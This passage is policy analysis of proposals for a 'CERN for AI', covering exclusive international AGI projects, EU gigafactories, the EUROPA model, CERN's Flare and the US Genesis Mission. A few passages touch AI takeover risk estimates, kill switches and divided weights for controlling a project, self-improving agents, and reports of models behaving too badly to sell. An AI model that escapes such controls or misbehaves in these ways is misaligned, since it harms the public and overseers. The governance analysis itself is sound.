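Competition puts pressure on safety. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that connecting a system to the internet and giving it more compute makes it both more capable and more commercially attractive, so cautious designs lose. Brundage adds that the best safety engineer in the world currently helps only one company, which may not be the one with the most advanced model. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and wrote the post *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, similarly complains in *The current bottleneck is political will* that competing companies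 don't adopt even basic safety practices known from the start. He reports tentative estimates by Greenblatt, published by Redwood Research, in which the conditional risk of an AI takeover is about 45% in roughly today's world and about 7% under a strong international agreement with enforcement and a slowdown. These are one person's guesses, and they concern an agreement to slow down, which governments could reach without merging laboratories.

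The best evidence on the other side is that companies sometimes stop anyway. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training, according to a commenter on *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform*, Segerie's page of short posts on LessWrong. Others there suspected that OpenAI had given up very little, because its training was producing models that behaved too badly to sell, but nobody in the discussion could show this. Still, a two-week pause after a serious security incident is weak evidence that competitors would tolerate a year-long one. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged another argument for competition, which is that a diversity of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one centralised and secretive organisation.

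Whether a sole project could avoid racing depends on how well the ban works. *Taking control* relies on a global cap on compute to keep the consortium out of a race. But better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute, so a fixed cap restricts them less every year. Hausenloy and colleagues would respond by lowering it. As the cap falls, however, it covers more ordinary work. *We can prevent AI disaster*, a public appeal for MAGIC, promises that the vast majority of AI research would be unaffected, much as rules on lethal pathogens leave most drug research alone. It may be hard to keep the cap effective for long without breaking that promise.

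Brundage allows that the ban may be imperfect. He expects the project to absorb technical ideas from around the world and let few out, and thinks it might stay ahead of China even if China had as much compute. If safety research fell behind, the project could slow down, but the number and competence of outside developers would limit how long it could do so. Forethought argues that even a few months could be hugely valuable during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. One could reasonably doubt that a coalition without China could wait much longer than that. This premise therefore seems true only in a weaker form, that an exclusive project could pause for about as long as its lead over everyone outside it.

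Persuading governments to join is probably the least plausible step. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in building bigger models if all the other major companies were willing. He said "I think so", and spoke of his old dream of an international equivalent of CERN, where the best minds would complete the final steps to AGI together, with philosophers, social scientists and economists involved. But he added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be no use unless the world agreed on at least some minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces a newsletter in which the journalist Robert Wright commented that it was easy for Hassabis to say he would support such a pause,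 since nobody expects the other companies to agree soon.

Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside. Forethought addresses it, starting from what the United States would want. Partners could share the cost, contribute researchers and guarantee the supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, close their markets to American AI or, at the extreme, attack data centres. The author acknowledges that many of these threats are far outside what governments would consider today, but thinks they would become more credible if leaders came to expect an intelligence explosion. He thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable in scale to electricity or the internet, which would also make an international project less likely. Expecting an intelligence explosion might also make the United States less willing to share AGI, because a president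 who thought it would confer a decisive advantage would have a stronger reason to keep it. At a UN Security Council debate that Segerie summarised, the United States rejected "centralized global governance" of AI.

The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, is also a discouraging precedent. Brundage concedes that his project might fail in the same way, but he sees two differences that could help. AI began in private companies rather than in a military programme, and its supply chain has chokepoints, such as the Dutch company ASML, the sole maker of a machine essential for producing advanced chips. The second difference seems more useful because it gives a coalition something concrete to withhold.

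### Power over the only project

The main drawback of every exclusive project is that it concentrates power. Whoever controlled the only advanced AI might have a decisive advantage over everyone else, including the governments that helped build it. When several developers compete, one can expose another's misconduct or offer a comparable tool to that developer's opponents. An exclusive project deliberately removes this protection, so it needs rules to replace it.

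Brundage cites CERN and electricity utilities as examples of centralised equipment under wide control. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because neither gives its operators the means to overpower their supervisors. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes internal safeguards, including auditors beyond normal government oversight, a team that estimates the risk of catastrophe separately from the people managing it, and a plan for responding to power grabs from inside the project. These safeguards would help against a reckless director but would do less to stop a host government from seizing the data centre with soldiers.

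Forethought's kill switches and divided weights are meant for that case, and they are better than votes because they could work after a government had stopped respecting the treaty. But the switches would have to work before anyone copied the decrypted weights or disabled the mechanism. They would also let each founder threaten to stop the whole project to get what it wanted, and would give hackers nine sets of officials to target. Secrecy makes supervision even harder. Under the MAGIC rules, a researcher who told the public about a dangerous decision could face prison, whereas Brundage wants strong protection for such people. If a project adopted MAGIC's security, its staff would need a way to report abuses to somebody outside the chain of command.

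Supporters of an international project reply that power may concentrate even without one. A company or country that won the race would face fewer restraints than a consortium, and Forethought argues that democratic partners would demand checks because each would fear the others. This argument is persuasive if the alternative is a single national project, but much less so if the alternative is several well-regulated companies. Forethought lists concentration of power among its main hesitations about choosing an international project over such companies. Governments might also create a monopoly over a useful industry to prevent a danger that never comes. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) lists as one possibility that not much happens after AGI, because progress meets bottlenecks and competitors soon catch up.

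### CERN or IAEA

Segerie objects that a CERN for AI distracts from an inspectorate like the IAEA and from a treaty setting red lines, meaning prohibitions on specified AI developments or uses. His objection applies to exclusive projects too, because he thinks a useful one would need a pause first. He assumes that AI safety lacks political will more than research, and that catastrophe could be months or a few years away, leaving no time to build a laboratory first.

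He argues that political agreement normally comes before institutions and technical details. The European Union passed its AI Act before it had set every threshold, and governments signed a general convention on the ozone layer before the Montreal Protocol imposed detailed controls. His nuclear example fits less well, since the IAEA was founded in 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty was not signed until 1968.

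The premise about political will is harder to maintain once somebody has to write the red lines down. A critic in the discussion on Segerie's page complained that the campaign had not named any specific line. He added that AI had already slightly lowered the barriers to prohibited weapons, which the UN secretary-general had suggested it should never do. Segerie replied that the suggestion was not the campaign's, and that negotiators had to settle the exact wording because even the campaign's core team was unsure about it. That is a fair answer for a petition, but inspectors would need precise wording and a test to go with it.

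Inspection has a mixed record even where the rules are clear. Lawfare examined how the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart dealt with Iran, Syria and Russia, and concluded that plans for an AI version must account for the difficulties those agencies met. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) preferred staged product launches with audits, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration's approach. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, thought an agency with access to the largest data centres would be useful but not enough to prevent international crises over AI. Segerie has come to doubt that a new global standards body would have enough power over both the United States and China. He now thinks a simple pause based on compute would be far easier to enforce than a system in which a body judges whether each company is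 complying.

Inspection and joint research can support each other, as in Belfield's pairing, and Hassabis has called for equivalents of both the IAEA and CERN. An agency that enforces a cap on compute needs to count chips and identify large training runs reliably. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* includes a dedicated project to develop technology for verifying agreements that limit AI development. Governments could fund that part alone, before agreeing on a treaty and without giving anyone a monopoly. It would not need to train a frontier model, and its goal would be much clearer than that of any of the exclusive projects, because members could test whether its tools let one country check another's data centres without learning its secrets.

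## Europe's plan, from research centre to sovereign model

The European Union is probably the best test so far of what happens when governments adopt the "CERN for AI" label. Since 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has invoked CERN to promote a research council and then a network of very large computing centres. In 2026 it also began backing a sovereign European model, meaning one that no foreign company or government can withdraw. Competition with the United States and China has been part of the plan from the start.

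### From a research council to gigafactories

Scientists had asked for something closer to the original CERN. Hoos and Irgens, who lead the board of Cairne (the confederation of laboratories formerly called CLAIRE), write that thousands of researchers and technologists have wanted a CERN for AI for nearly ten years. They want a coalition of EU members and like-minded countries to found a research centre and restore Europe's technological sovereignty, since Europe now depends on a few American companies. Even this version has no obvious end point, because Europe could lose its independence again whenever foreign technology moved ahead.

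In her 2024 political guidelines, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised to propose a European AI Research Council that would pool resources much as CERN does. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) quotes the passage, in which she also said that Europe must focus on becoming "a global leader in AI innovation". The proposed council therefore had a goal like that of a project meant to win an AI race before anyone had designed the institution.

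By February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen was applying the CERN comparison to computing centres. At a summit in Paris she launched InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). Science|Business reported that the EU would supply €50 billion and that the private sector had pledged the rest. In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), she said that past summits had laid the groundwork for AI safety and that this one was about action. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform quotes her as calling the partnership "akin to a CERN for AI", which would let all scientists and companies develop the most advanced very large models.

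Each gigafactory would hold about 100,000 advanced AI chips. In its action plan, quoted by AIwire (2025), the Commission traces the inspiration to the ambition behind CERN and expects researchers, entrepreneurs and investors to pursue "moonshots" in fields such as healthcare and robotics. Here the CERN label refers to a general facility with no limit on capability, since its users are supposed to train very large models.

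### The Centre for Future Generations blueprint

Shortly before the Paris summit, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a detailed blueprint for a different institution. Its mission would be to pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI and speed up applications that benefit society. Some of its programmes would do basic research, for example on AI architectures with mathematical guarantees about their outputs. Others would scale up promising methods into large models, apply those models to problems such as cybersecurity and managing power grids, or develop hardware.

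The structure comes from DARPA, which gives individual programme directors unusual freedom to choose and fund risky research. A prospective director would first spend three months refining a plan with a panel of independent experts. The plan would have to include a strategy, the resources required, measures of success and checkpoints. If the leadership approved it, the director could award grants and choose partners with little interference, although experts would review progress at the checkpoints. After five to seven years the programme would end, and its staff would concentrate on passing the results to companies and other users. The Centre wants programmes so ambitious that the institution would be worth its cost even if only about 10% met their goals.

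Universities and companies across Europe would do much of the research. In-house teams would do dual-use work and train large models, often in secure buildings. The institution would release its early models openly, license more dangerous ones to approved firms, and keep the most dangerous on its own computers, where customers could use them without obtaining the weights.

Political representatives of the member countries would sit on the main board, which would control strategy but not daily operations. One of two expert boards would audit whether the work still served the mission. As a sensible precaution, the Centre would also reserve at least 25% of compute and staff spending for basic research, because it expects resources to drift towards quick wins otherwise.

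The Centre estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. Most of the money would pay for about 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips, and the buildings and networks around them. The estimate comes from a 2024 report for the Centre by Juijn and colleagues, who break down a total of €31.5 billion as follows.

| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| 200,000 superchips at about €65,000 each | €13 billion |
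| Buildings, cooling and other physical infrastructure | €6.5 billion |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion |
| 3,000 staff at an average of €500,000 a year | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion |
| Other operations | €1 billion |

The energy figure looks too high, since the report's own assumptions about power use and prices give about €0.9 billion, but the difference is small compared with the cost of the chips. A bigger obstacle to limiting the budget is that AI chips last about four years on average. The Centre acknowledges that the institution would need long-term funding, so the €30–35 billion is a starting cost with no final total.

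### Whether "trustworthy" sets a limit

Each programme in the blueprint would be well bounded, with a time limit and measures of success, but the institution as a whole would not be. There is no accepted test for whether a general-purpose AI system is trustworthy, and a system that passed one test might need another when it became more capable. The Centre proposes stricter safeguards as models cross capability thresholds, but these would affect how the institution advances without setting a point at which it should stop.

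In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki insist that the overarching goal should always be to invent truly trustworthy AI. They also promise a "multi-trillion euro market share", technological sovereignty, and dividends for participating companies and countries. The blueprint's two most basic requirements also concern strength. The institution must one day be able to responsibly advance the world's most capable AI systems, and it must improve Europe's competitiveness and security from its first day.

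Juijn and colleagues arrived at 200,000 superchips by asking what would make the institution competitive with the leading private companies by 2026. They advise Europe to explore neglected approaches to AI rather than try to beat American companies at their own methods. But they justify so much compute partly by arguing that whichever approach works will need to be scaled up to a competitive size. By that reasoning, Europe would need to order more chips if the leading companies bought more.

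The best defence of the plan is that trustworthiness and market share might support each other. The Centre argues that hospitals and manufacturers hesitate to adopt AI they cannot rely on, and cites a Deloitte finding that organisations that trust AI are 26% more likely to adopt it. If that is right, safer models would sell better, but sales would only reward safety while customers could tell which models were reliable. If a model failed a reliability test that few customers understood, and delaying it would cost the members a large licensing contract, governments that had paid billions in the hope of a return would have a reason to relax the test. A charter could guard against this by forbidding larger models until existing ones had passed specified tests, whatever the commercial cost.

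### One laboratory or many computing centres

Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of borrowing CERN's name while establishing nothing that resembles it. They attribute CERN's success to six features:

- a treaty that gives it legitimacy and financial stability;
- independence from industry and from individual governments, with public money only;
- a council with one scientific and one political delegate from each member;
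- long-term funding;
- a single concentrated site;
- scientists who visit from all over Europe and take their knowledge home.

The gigafactories clearly lack at least a treaty, purely public funding and a single site. Hoos and Irgens represent laboratories that would probably gain from the centre they want, but that does not make the comparison wrong. The blueprint would not fully satisfy them either, because it relies on an EU legal body instead of a treaty, accepts private money and gives all the member countries' seats to political representatives.

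The Commission argues that Europe needs to give many people access to compute. In early 2026, EuroHPC, the public supercomputing network, was already overseeing 19 smaller "AI factories" and 13 associated sites, which offer free support to start-ups and small firms (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Von der Leyen said in Paris that the gigafactories would serve everyone and "not just the biggest" companies. A shared network also avoids staking the whole budget on one laboratory's choice of research. It can also start sooner than a new treaty organisation, which would probably take years. EuroHPC, which has the same legal form that the Centre recommends, began operating ten months after the Commission proposed it.

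Juijn and colleagues object that a network spread across every participating country would waste money, because chips training one model must exchange data at high speed. They recommend one to five campuses with at least 40,000 superchips (80,000 chips) each. Their objection was strong against the AI factories, which could each afford only about 5,000 superchips, but it is weaker against gigafactories of 100,000 chips. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*, von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe was planning seven gigafactories and mobilising around €30 billion. On paper, that is about as much money as the blueprint asked for, and more chips. The plan mainly lacks a laboratory with its own researchers and a mission to make AI trustworthy.

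Switzerland hosts CERN but could be left out of a European institution modelled on CERN. The Centre wants Switzerland as a founding member, alongside Britain and Canada. But it would create the institution as a joint undertaking, an EU body for public-private research. Non-EU countries can join such a body through association with EU programmes such as Horizon Europe, the EU's main research fund, so Swiss membership would depend on Switzerland's wider relations with the EU. The treaty that Hoos and Irgens want would let Switzerland join on the same terms as other countries.

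### RAISE and the Frontier AI Initiative

RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe) is closer to what the scientists requested. The European Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI* describes an open call for a pilot of RAISE's "Science for AI" branch, which would fund basic research to advance AI and produce scientific breakthroughs. Grants suit bounded projects because they can specify a result and a date. But they do not create a common laboratory, and Hoos and Irgens dismiss the Commission's AI-for-science plans as largely a bundle of Horizon Europe calls.

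The Commission announced a separate Frontier AI Initiative in October 2025 and launched it in Berlin that November. Its aims are competitiveness, sovereignty and security in "trustworthy frontier AI". The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* described it as a joint effort by France, Germany and the Commission that would start in early 2026 and become the world's best-funded non-profit AI initiative. In February 2026, Bertuzzi's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* reported plans for a world-leading non-profit laboratory that would do research too early-stage for companies to sell and then create spin-out firms. Its funding, location and leadership were still undecided.

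More than 100 experts then advised the Commission, and the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026) summarised their views in July. They thought the next one to two years could be decisive. But they pointed out that private investment drives frontier development worldwide, so their first priority was better market conditions, especially more compute and the energy to power it. Some also wanted selective public investment in risky research. The AI Office still planned to sort the recommendations by priority, so the initiative was some way from having a charter that outsiders could test.

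Germany moved faster on its own. SPRIND (2026), its agency for breakthrough innovation, chose ten teams from five countries that July for a €125 million competition to build laboratories that can compete with the United States and China. Each team can win up to €26.5 million, so at most four could receive the full amount. The agency will presumably have to drop some teams, as an ARPA-style director would.

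### The Grand Challenge and EUROPA

The European Commission launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition with a single winner, on 13 February 2026. According to the Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the winner would train an open model equivalent in size to at least 400 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. The model was meant to outperform state-of-the-art systems on a range of relevant tasks. The prize was up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for one year, a figure EuroHPC JU confirmed.

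On 19 June the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. Its announcement, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), says the model will cover all 24 official EU languages. It quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for tech sovereignty, as saying that Europe "can match the best". Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres* suggests that Domyn appealed to the Commission because it specialises in models that customers run on their own equipment.

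The public contribution is modest. Juijn and colleagues counted about 32,000 AI chips in EuroHPC's machines in 2024, so the prize's 2.5% share would be 800 chips. The network has grown since, but even if it had tripled, the prize would provide less than half the 5,760 chips that Clubic reports in Domyn's own cluster. A private company may therefore supply much of the compute for Europe's sovereign model. Domyn's independence is also limited, because its chips come from Nvidia and its backers include G42, an Abu Dhabi investor, according to Money.bg's *Ferrari на изкуствения интелект*.

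EUROPA is a fairly well-bounded task. Anyone will be able to check whether the consortium has released an open model of the required size that works in 24 languages, and the public compute runs out after a year. But 400 billion parameters is a minimum, so it doesn't limit capability, and size is a poor measure of quality. The requirement to outperform the state of the art also gets harder to meet as other models improve. A model that worked well in Maltese and ran cheaply in a ministry's own data centre could be very useful and still fail that requirement.

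A more modest case for the project is as a backup if Europe loses access to advanced models. The Record reports that an American restriction in 2026, since withdrawn, barred foreign nationals, including EU customers, from some of them. The Commission could ask EUROPA for a backup that would keep named public services running if this happened again, and officials could test whether it worked. The experts who advised the Commission warned that models behind the frontier are an imperfect substitute, but a backup does not have to be perfect. This would be much easier to achieve than matching the best models.

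*歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026) reported in October that Domyn expects to release the model in 2027, with about 500 billion parameters. That month the company released a small, 4-billion-parameter model trained on Leonardo, one of EuroHPC's supercomputers. Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, said that Europe had the technical resources but needed more investment, and that European companies still had to be persuaded to use European systems.

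Von der Leyen has kept changing how she describes the goal. In September 2026 she said that Europe did not need to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech Ambitions* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) called this a major shift from the previous year. She also called on Europe to "pace the frontier" and planned to bring leading American laboratories together to discuss the risks. But on 30 November she said that Europe needed to "speed up" on frontier models and called access to the most advanced ones a question of geopolitical power, according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*.

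The two positions are compatible if Europe mostly uses foreign models while building some of its own, but they suggest different budgets. The industrial AI plan that she received that day leans towards the second. IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026) reports that the plan aims to raise Europe's share of global computing capacity to 15%. The EU envoy in the headline of Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) gives a similarly urgent deadline. The 15% target is measurable, but Europe could meet it one year and miss it the next, without losing any capacity, if other regions added capacity faster.

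### Flare

The original CERN has joined an AI project with a much narrower purpose. On 15 October 2026 it signed a statement of intent with the French company Mistral to build Flare, a "Large Physics Model" for particle collisions, Reuters reported. Flare will use the same idea as large language models but learn from billions of simulated collisions instead of text. CERN already uses different AI tools for different steps in turning raw detector data into pictures of each collision. It wants Flare to replace some of the specialised algorithms that reconstruct and identify particles.

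Physicists could test Flare against those algorithms, and the result wouldn't depend on what an American or Chinese laboratory had built. CERN also has a practical reason to want Flare, because it expects the volume of collisions to increase tenfold after an upgrade around 2030. The project has a clear purpose, but the partners disclosed no budget or timeline. They also said the models could later serve other sciences. CERN's Convention confines its own research to high-energy physics, so Mistral would probably have to lead that expansion.

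## National programmes that use AI for science

Flare is one model for one branch of physics. The US Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025, takes a similar approach to dozens of fields, from fusion power to childhood cancer. Many of its projects have an end point that outsiders could check, but the programme as a whole does not, and the government promotes it as part of a race.

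### The order and the platform

The order put the Department of Energy in charge. The department has 17 national laboratories, with particle accelerators, supercomputers and decades of experimental data. It also maintains the country's nuclear weapons through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), so the mission had both a civilian and a military side from the start. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission.

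The central piece of infrastructure is the American Science and Security Platform. Under the White House order, it has six parts:

- supercomputers and secure cloud computing;
- AI frameworks, including agents that explore designs and evaluate experiments;
- tools for simulation and prediction;
- foundation models for particular sciences, meaning large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks in a field;
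- datasets from government, companies and simulations;
- equipment for experiments and manufacturing that AI can help to run.

A search for a heat-resistant alloy shows how these parts could work together. A model trained on the laboratories' records would propose thousands of candidates. Supercomputer simulations would eliminate most of them, and a robotic laboratory would make and measure the rest. The measurements would go back into the training data, which should improve the next round of proposals.

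Two civilian groups are building much of the platform alongside NNSA-funded teams, according to Department of Energy slides. The American Science Cloud will store data and models and give researchers a common way to use computers at different laboratories. The Transformational AI Models Consortium prepares data, evaluates models and writes software that teams in different fields can reuse. Preparing the data may be the slowest part. Gil said in FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that making a dataset ready for AI takes far more than offering it for download. Staff had prepared hundreds of datasets by November 2026, but he said a huge amount of work remained.

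### From a challenge to a result

The order gave the Department of Energy 60 days to draw up its first list of challenges. The department published 26 on 12 February 2026, about three weeks late. Its *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* gives each challenge a page on the problem, how AI might help and why the department is suited to the work. The challenges include designing materials to order, running particle accelerators automatically, predicting water supplies and linking the design of nuclear weapons more closely to their production. The Institute for Progress (IFP) found that most of the challenges came from research already under way at the national laboratories.

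Gil does not think AI suits every problem. Zhang (2026) reported in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* that he looks for problems with good "data scaling laws", meaning that a model keeps improving as it grows and learns from more data. He said a model of nuclear and particle physics at Brookhaven National Laboratory showed this pattern. Its developers had used 300 petabytes of data from a particle collider.

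In March 2026 the department invited teams to apply for funding in either of two phases. Phase I teams receive $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to build AI into one research workflow and measure whether the result is promising enough to justify a larger project. After six months, or nine if the team asks for an extension, officials decide whether it may compete for Phase II. Phase II awards are $6 million to $15 million over three years, and teams that have already met the aims of Phase I elsewhere can apply directly. IFP notes that Phase II teams must combine national laboratories, companies, and universities or other nonprofits.

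The department received more than 5,000 proposals, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. In July it selected 278 projects, of which universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. It added more in October, bringing the total to 297. One of the new Phase II projects, led by the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems, will build a digital twin of SPARC, a fusion demonstration device. A digital twin is a computer model that mirrors a physical machine, so operators can try out settings without risking the machine. Teams usually own any inventions their projects produce, and the government receives the right to use them.

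The phases are a sensible way to limit research whose results nobody can predict. A team with a weak idea stops within a year, after costing less than a million dollars, and even a team with a good idea has a budget and an end date. Officials can judge that team's work without comparing it with China's achievements.

### How much of the money is new

The government has announced several large sums for Genesis. They overlap and cover different periods, so adding them together would overstate the programme's size.

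| Announcement | What it covers | How much is new |
|---|---|---|
| $320 million, December 2025 | The science cloud, the model consortium, 14 robotics projects and 37 awards for data and models | A mixture of new and earlier programmes |
| $293 million, March 2026 | The call for teams to work on the challenges | Mostly regular research funds |
| 278 projects, July 2026 | Teams chosen to negotiate awards under the call | No total given |
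| Over $800 million, July 2026 | Partners' compute, model access, expertise and some cash | Additional to the federal budget, but mostly in kind |
| Over $5 billion, July 2026 | Commitments from more than 15 federal agencies | Unclear, and partly dependent on future budgets |

In 2024, before Genesis existed, the Department of Energy opened some of the competitions that led to the first $320 million in awards, as Zhang points out in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025). The department's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) presents that money as the start of the platform. The order committed no money. IFP traces most of the $320 million, and most of the funding for the later call, to the department's ordinary annual budget and to funds that the laboratories control.

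The clearest additional money came from the tax and spending law of July 2025, which Congress passed four months before the order. It gave the department $150 million for AI in science and engineering. It also gave the NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, $115 million for its own AI work, about 43% of the $265 million total.

Selection in July did not guarantee a grant, because officials could still cancel negotiations for any reason, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest selected project is worth $60 million over three years, four times the maximum for a Phase II award in the original call. The 12 Phase II awards in October totalled $159 million, an average of about $13 million.

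The partners' contributions are hard to value. The $800 million counted by the Department of Energy (2026) included some direct funding, along with computing credits, access to AI models, cloud services and scientific expertise. By November the total had reached $2.5 billion. If the companies valued their computing at the prices they charge customers, the contributions cost them less than the stated total. Recipients also cannot use credits to pay graduate students or repair instruments.

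The $5 billion is even more mixed. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes agencies contributing research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities. Skinner (2026), writing for the science policy organisation SSTI, collected some of the separate announcements. The National Science Foundation committed $400 million over four years to 20 laboratories that scientists can program remotely. The Department of War expected to commit over $200 million in the 2026 fiscal year and over $1.3 billion in 2027. If the $5 billion includes both military sums, they make up about 30% of it, and most of that share depends on the budget for fiscal year 2027, which had not begun when the White House made its announcement.

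The administration had tried to cut the budget that pays for much of this work. It proposed a 7% reduction for the department's Office of Science in the 2026 fiscal year, Representative Deborah Ross told a hearing on Genesis. She supported the mission but objected that the administration had also terminated billions of dollars in grants and fired scientists. On a budget of around $8 billion, the proposed cut would be about $560 million, nearly as much as the first awards and the March call combined. Congress does not appear to have made the cut, since *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission* (2026) puts the office's funding for the year at $8.4 billion.

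For 2027 the White House requested $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office that would support Genesis and build supercomputers. FedScoop reported that both chambers of Congress had rejected the proposal. A draft from Senate appropriators would instead allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. That cap could also protect funding for other research. In late November the department was still funded at 2026 levels under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December.

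Genesis therefore looks mainly like a reorganisation of existing research, with some new money and a large amount of donated computing. If officials have only relabelled projects that would have happened anyway, no scientist has lost a grant, but the change is more harmful if physicists whose work does not need AI must now compete for less funding. According to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds in this way. The dispute would be easier to settle if the department published which budget line paid for each award and what that line had funded the year before.

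### What limits the mission

The challenges vary widely in how clearly they define success. The nuclear energy challenge aims to build reactors at least twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half, and an engineer could check both figures against an agreed baseline. Digitising eight decades of nuclear records also has a clear end point. The electricity grid target is weaker, because the department's slides give it as improving cost and reliability "by up to 10 percent", which even a tiny improvement would satisfy. IFP's summary of the same challenge gives the figure as at least 10%, which sets a minimum.

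Some other challenges resemble race mandates. Success in "Securing U.S. Leadership in Data Centers" depends on what other countries build, and the microelectronics page mentions leapfrogging foreign semiconductor technology. A team could design an excellent chip and still fail by that standard if a Taiwanese company designed a better one in the same year.

The mission sets no limit on AI capability. Most of its projects involve models for a single field, which may turn out to be limited in practice, but the order does not require them to be. The Transformational AI Models Consortium is supposed to build "self-improving AI models" for science and engineering, and it has one team for AI self-improvement and another for safety and security. Self-improvement here might mean only that a model of a fusion plasma updates itself after each experiment. It could also mean that agents improve the software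 used to build other agents, which is much closer to what worries people about the AI race. A charter could permit the first kind of self-improvement and require special approval for the second.

The order limits who may use the platform more than what they may do with it. It calls for strict vetting of users and compliance with rules on classified information, privacy and exports. Unlike CERN's Convention, it does not ban military work. The White House's list of July 2026 includes cures for childhood cancer, for which the health department will provide patient data and the Department of Energy supercomputers. The list also includes using AI agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear weapon components.

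The Department of Energy and its predecessors have done both civilian science and nuclear weapons work for decades. The NNSA manages the security challenges through a separate process, so civilian and weapons researchers would not compete for the same grants. But the two sides are developing the core of the platform together. A better agent for planning experiments could help either side, and a foreign government could not tell from the platform's growth which side had benefited more.

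The main limit on the funding is that Congress approves it one year at a time. The stated period is a decade, but Gil gave no timeframe when a congressman asked for one in December 2025.

### Doubling what?

The order contains no target for scientific output. In its announcement the same day, the Department of Energy promised to double productivity within a decade. In July 2026 the White House described the aim as doubling the country's R&D output. These are different aims, because productivity is output divided by the resources used. A government could double output by doubling the budget, with no improvement in productivity. It could also double productivity by halving the budget and keeping output constant.

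Either version would require growth of about 7% a year for ten years in a quantity that has no accepted unit. Gil has suggested four measures of success: computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, the models' ability to solve problems, and the number of scientists who adopt them. These are useful for managing the platform, but they measure tools and their use, so the department could do well on all four while the rate of important discoveries stayed the same.

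Even a reliable measure of output would not show what caused a change. Gil puts American R&D spending at $1 trillion a year, so the $5 billion announced in July is about half a percent of one year's total. If scientific output doubled by 2035, commercial AI tools might be the main cause, and Genesis could take credit for changes that would have happened without it. If output did not double, Genesis might look like a failure even if it had been very productive, because it was too small to affect the national figure.

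A more workable target would apply to the tasks the mission tries to speed up. The department could record how long it now takes, and how much it costs, to qualify a new reactor material or tune an accelerator. It could then compare teams that use the platform with similar teams that don't. Outsiders could check each result, though even several such results would not amount to doubling American science.

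### The race language

The order's purpose section states that the United States is in a "race for global technology dominance" in AI, makes the usual comparison with the Manhattan Project, and promises to further American "technological dominance and global strategic leadership". The section that establishes the mission, however, defines it as an effort to apply AI to scientific discovery, and none of the deadlines requires the United States to be ahead of anyone. The legal instructions are therefore closer to an open-ended science programme than to a mandate to win a race.

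The publicity has made the race more prominent. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) gives "to win and stay ahead in the AI race" as one reason for the platform. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the website where the government promises to win a race for "Super Intelligence", calls Genesis the nation's flagship programme for science. By October 2026 the Department of Energy had adopted the same vocabulary. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier announcements had "AI", although the project titles still use "AI". One project will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold to train models that could help scientists engineer hardier crops. This work is useful but has little to do with AI that surpasses human intelligence.

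One interpretation is that the AI race now drives a scientific programme. The Department of War's large contribution supports this view, as do the challenges defined by American leadership and the absence of any limit on capability. Gil himself argued at the hearing in December 2025 that AI models could speed up some work by 100 to 10,000 times, so an adversary that adopted them faster would be a thousand times better rather than 10% better. If the race is the reason for the programme, solving all 26 challenges would not be a reason to end it.

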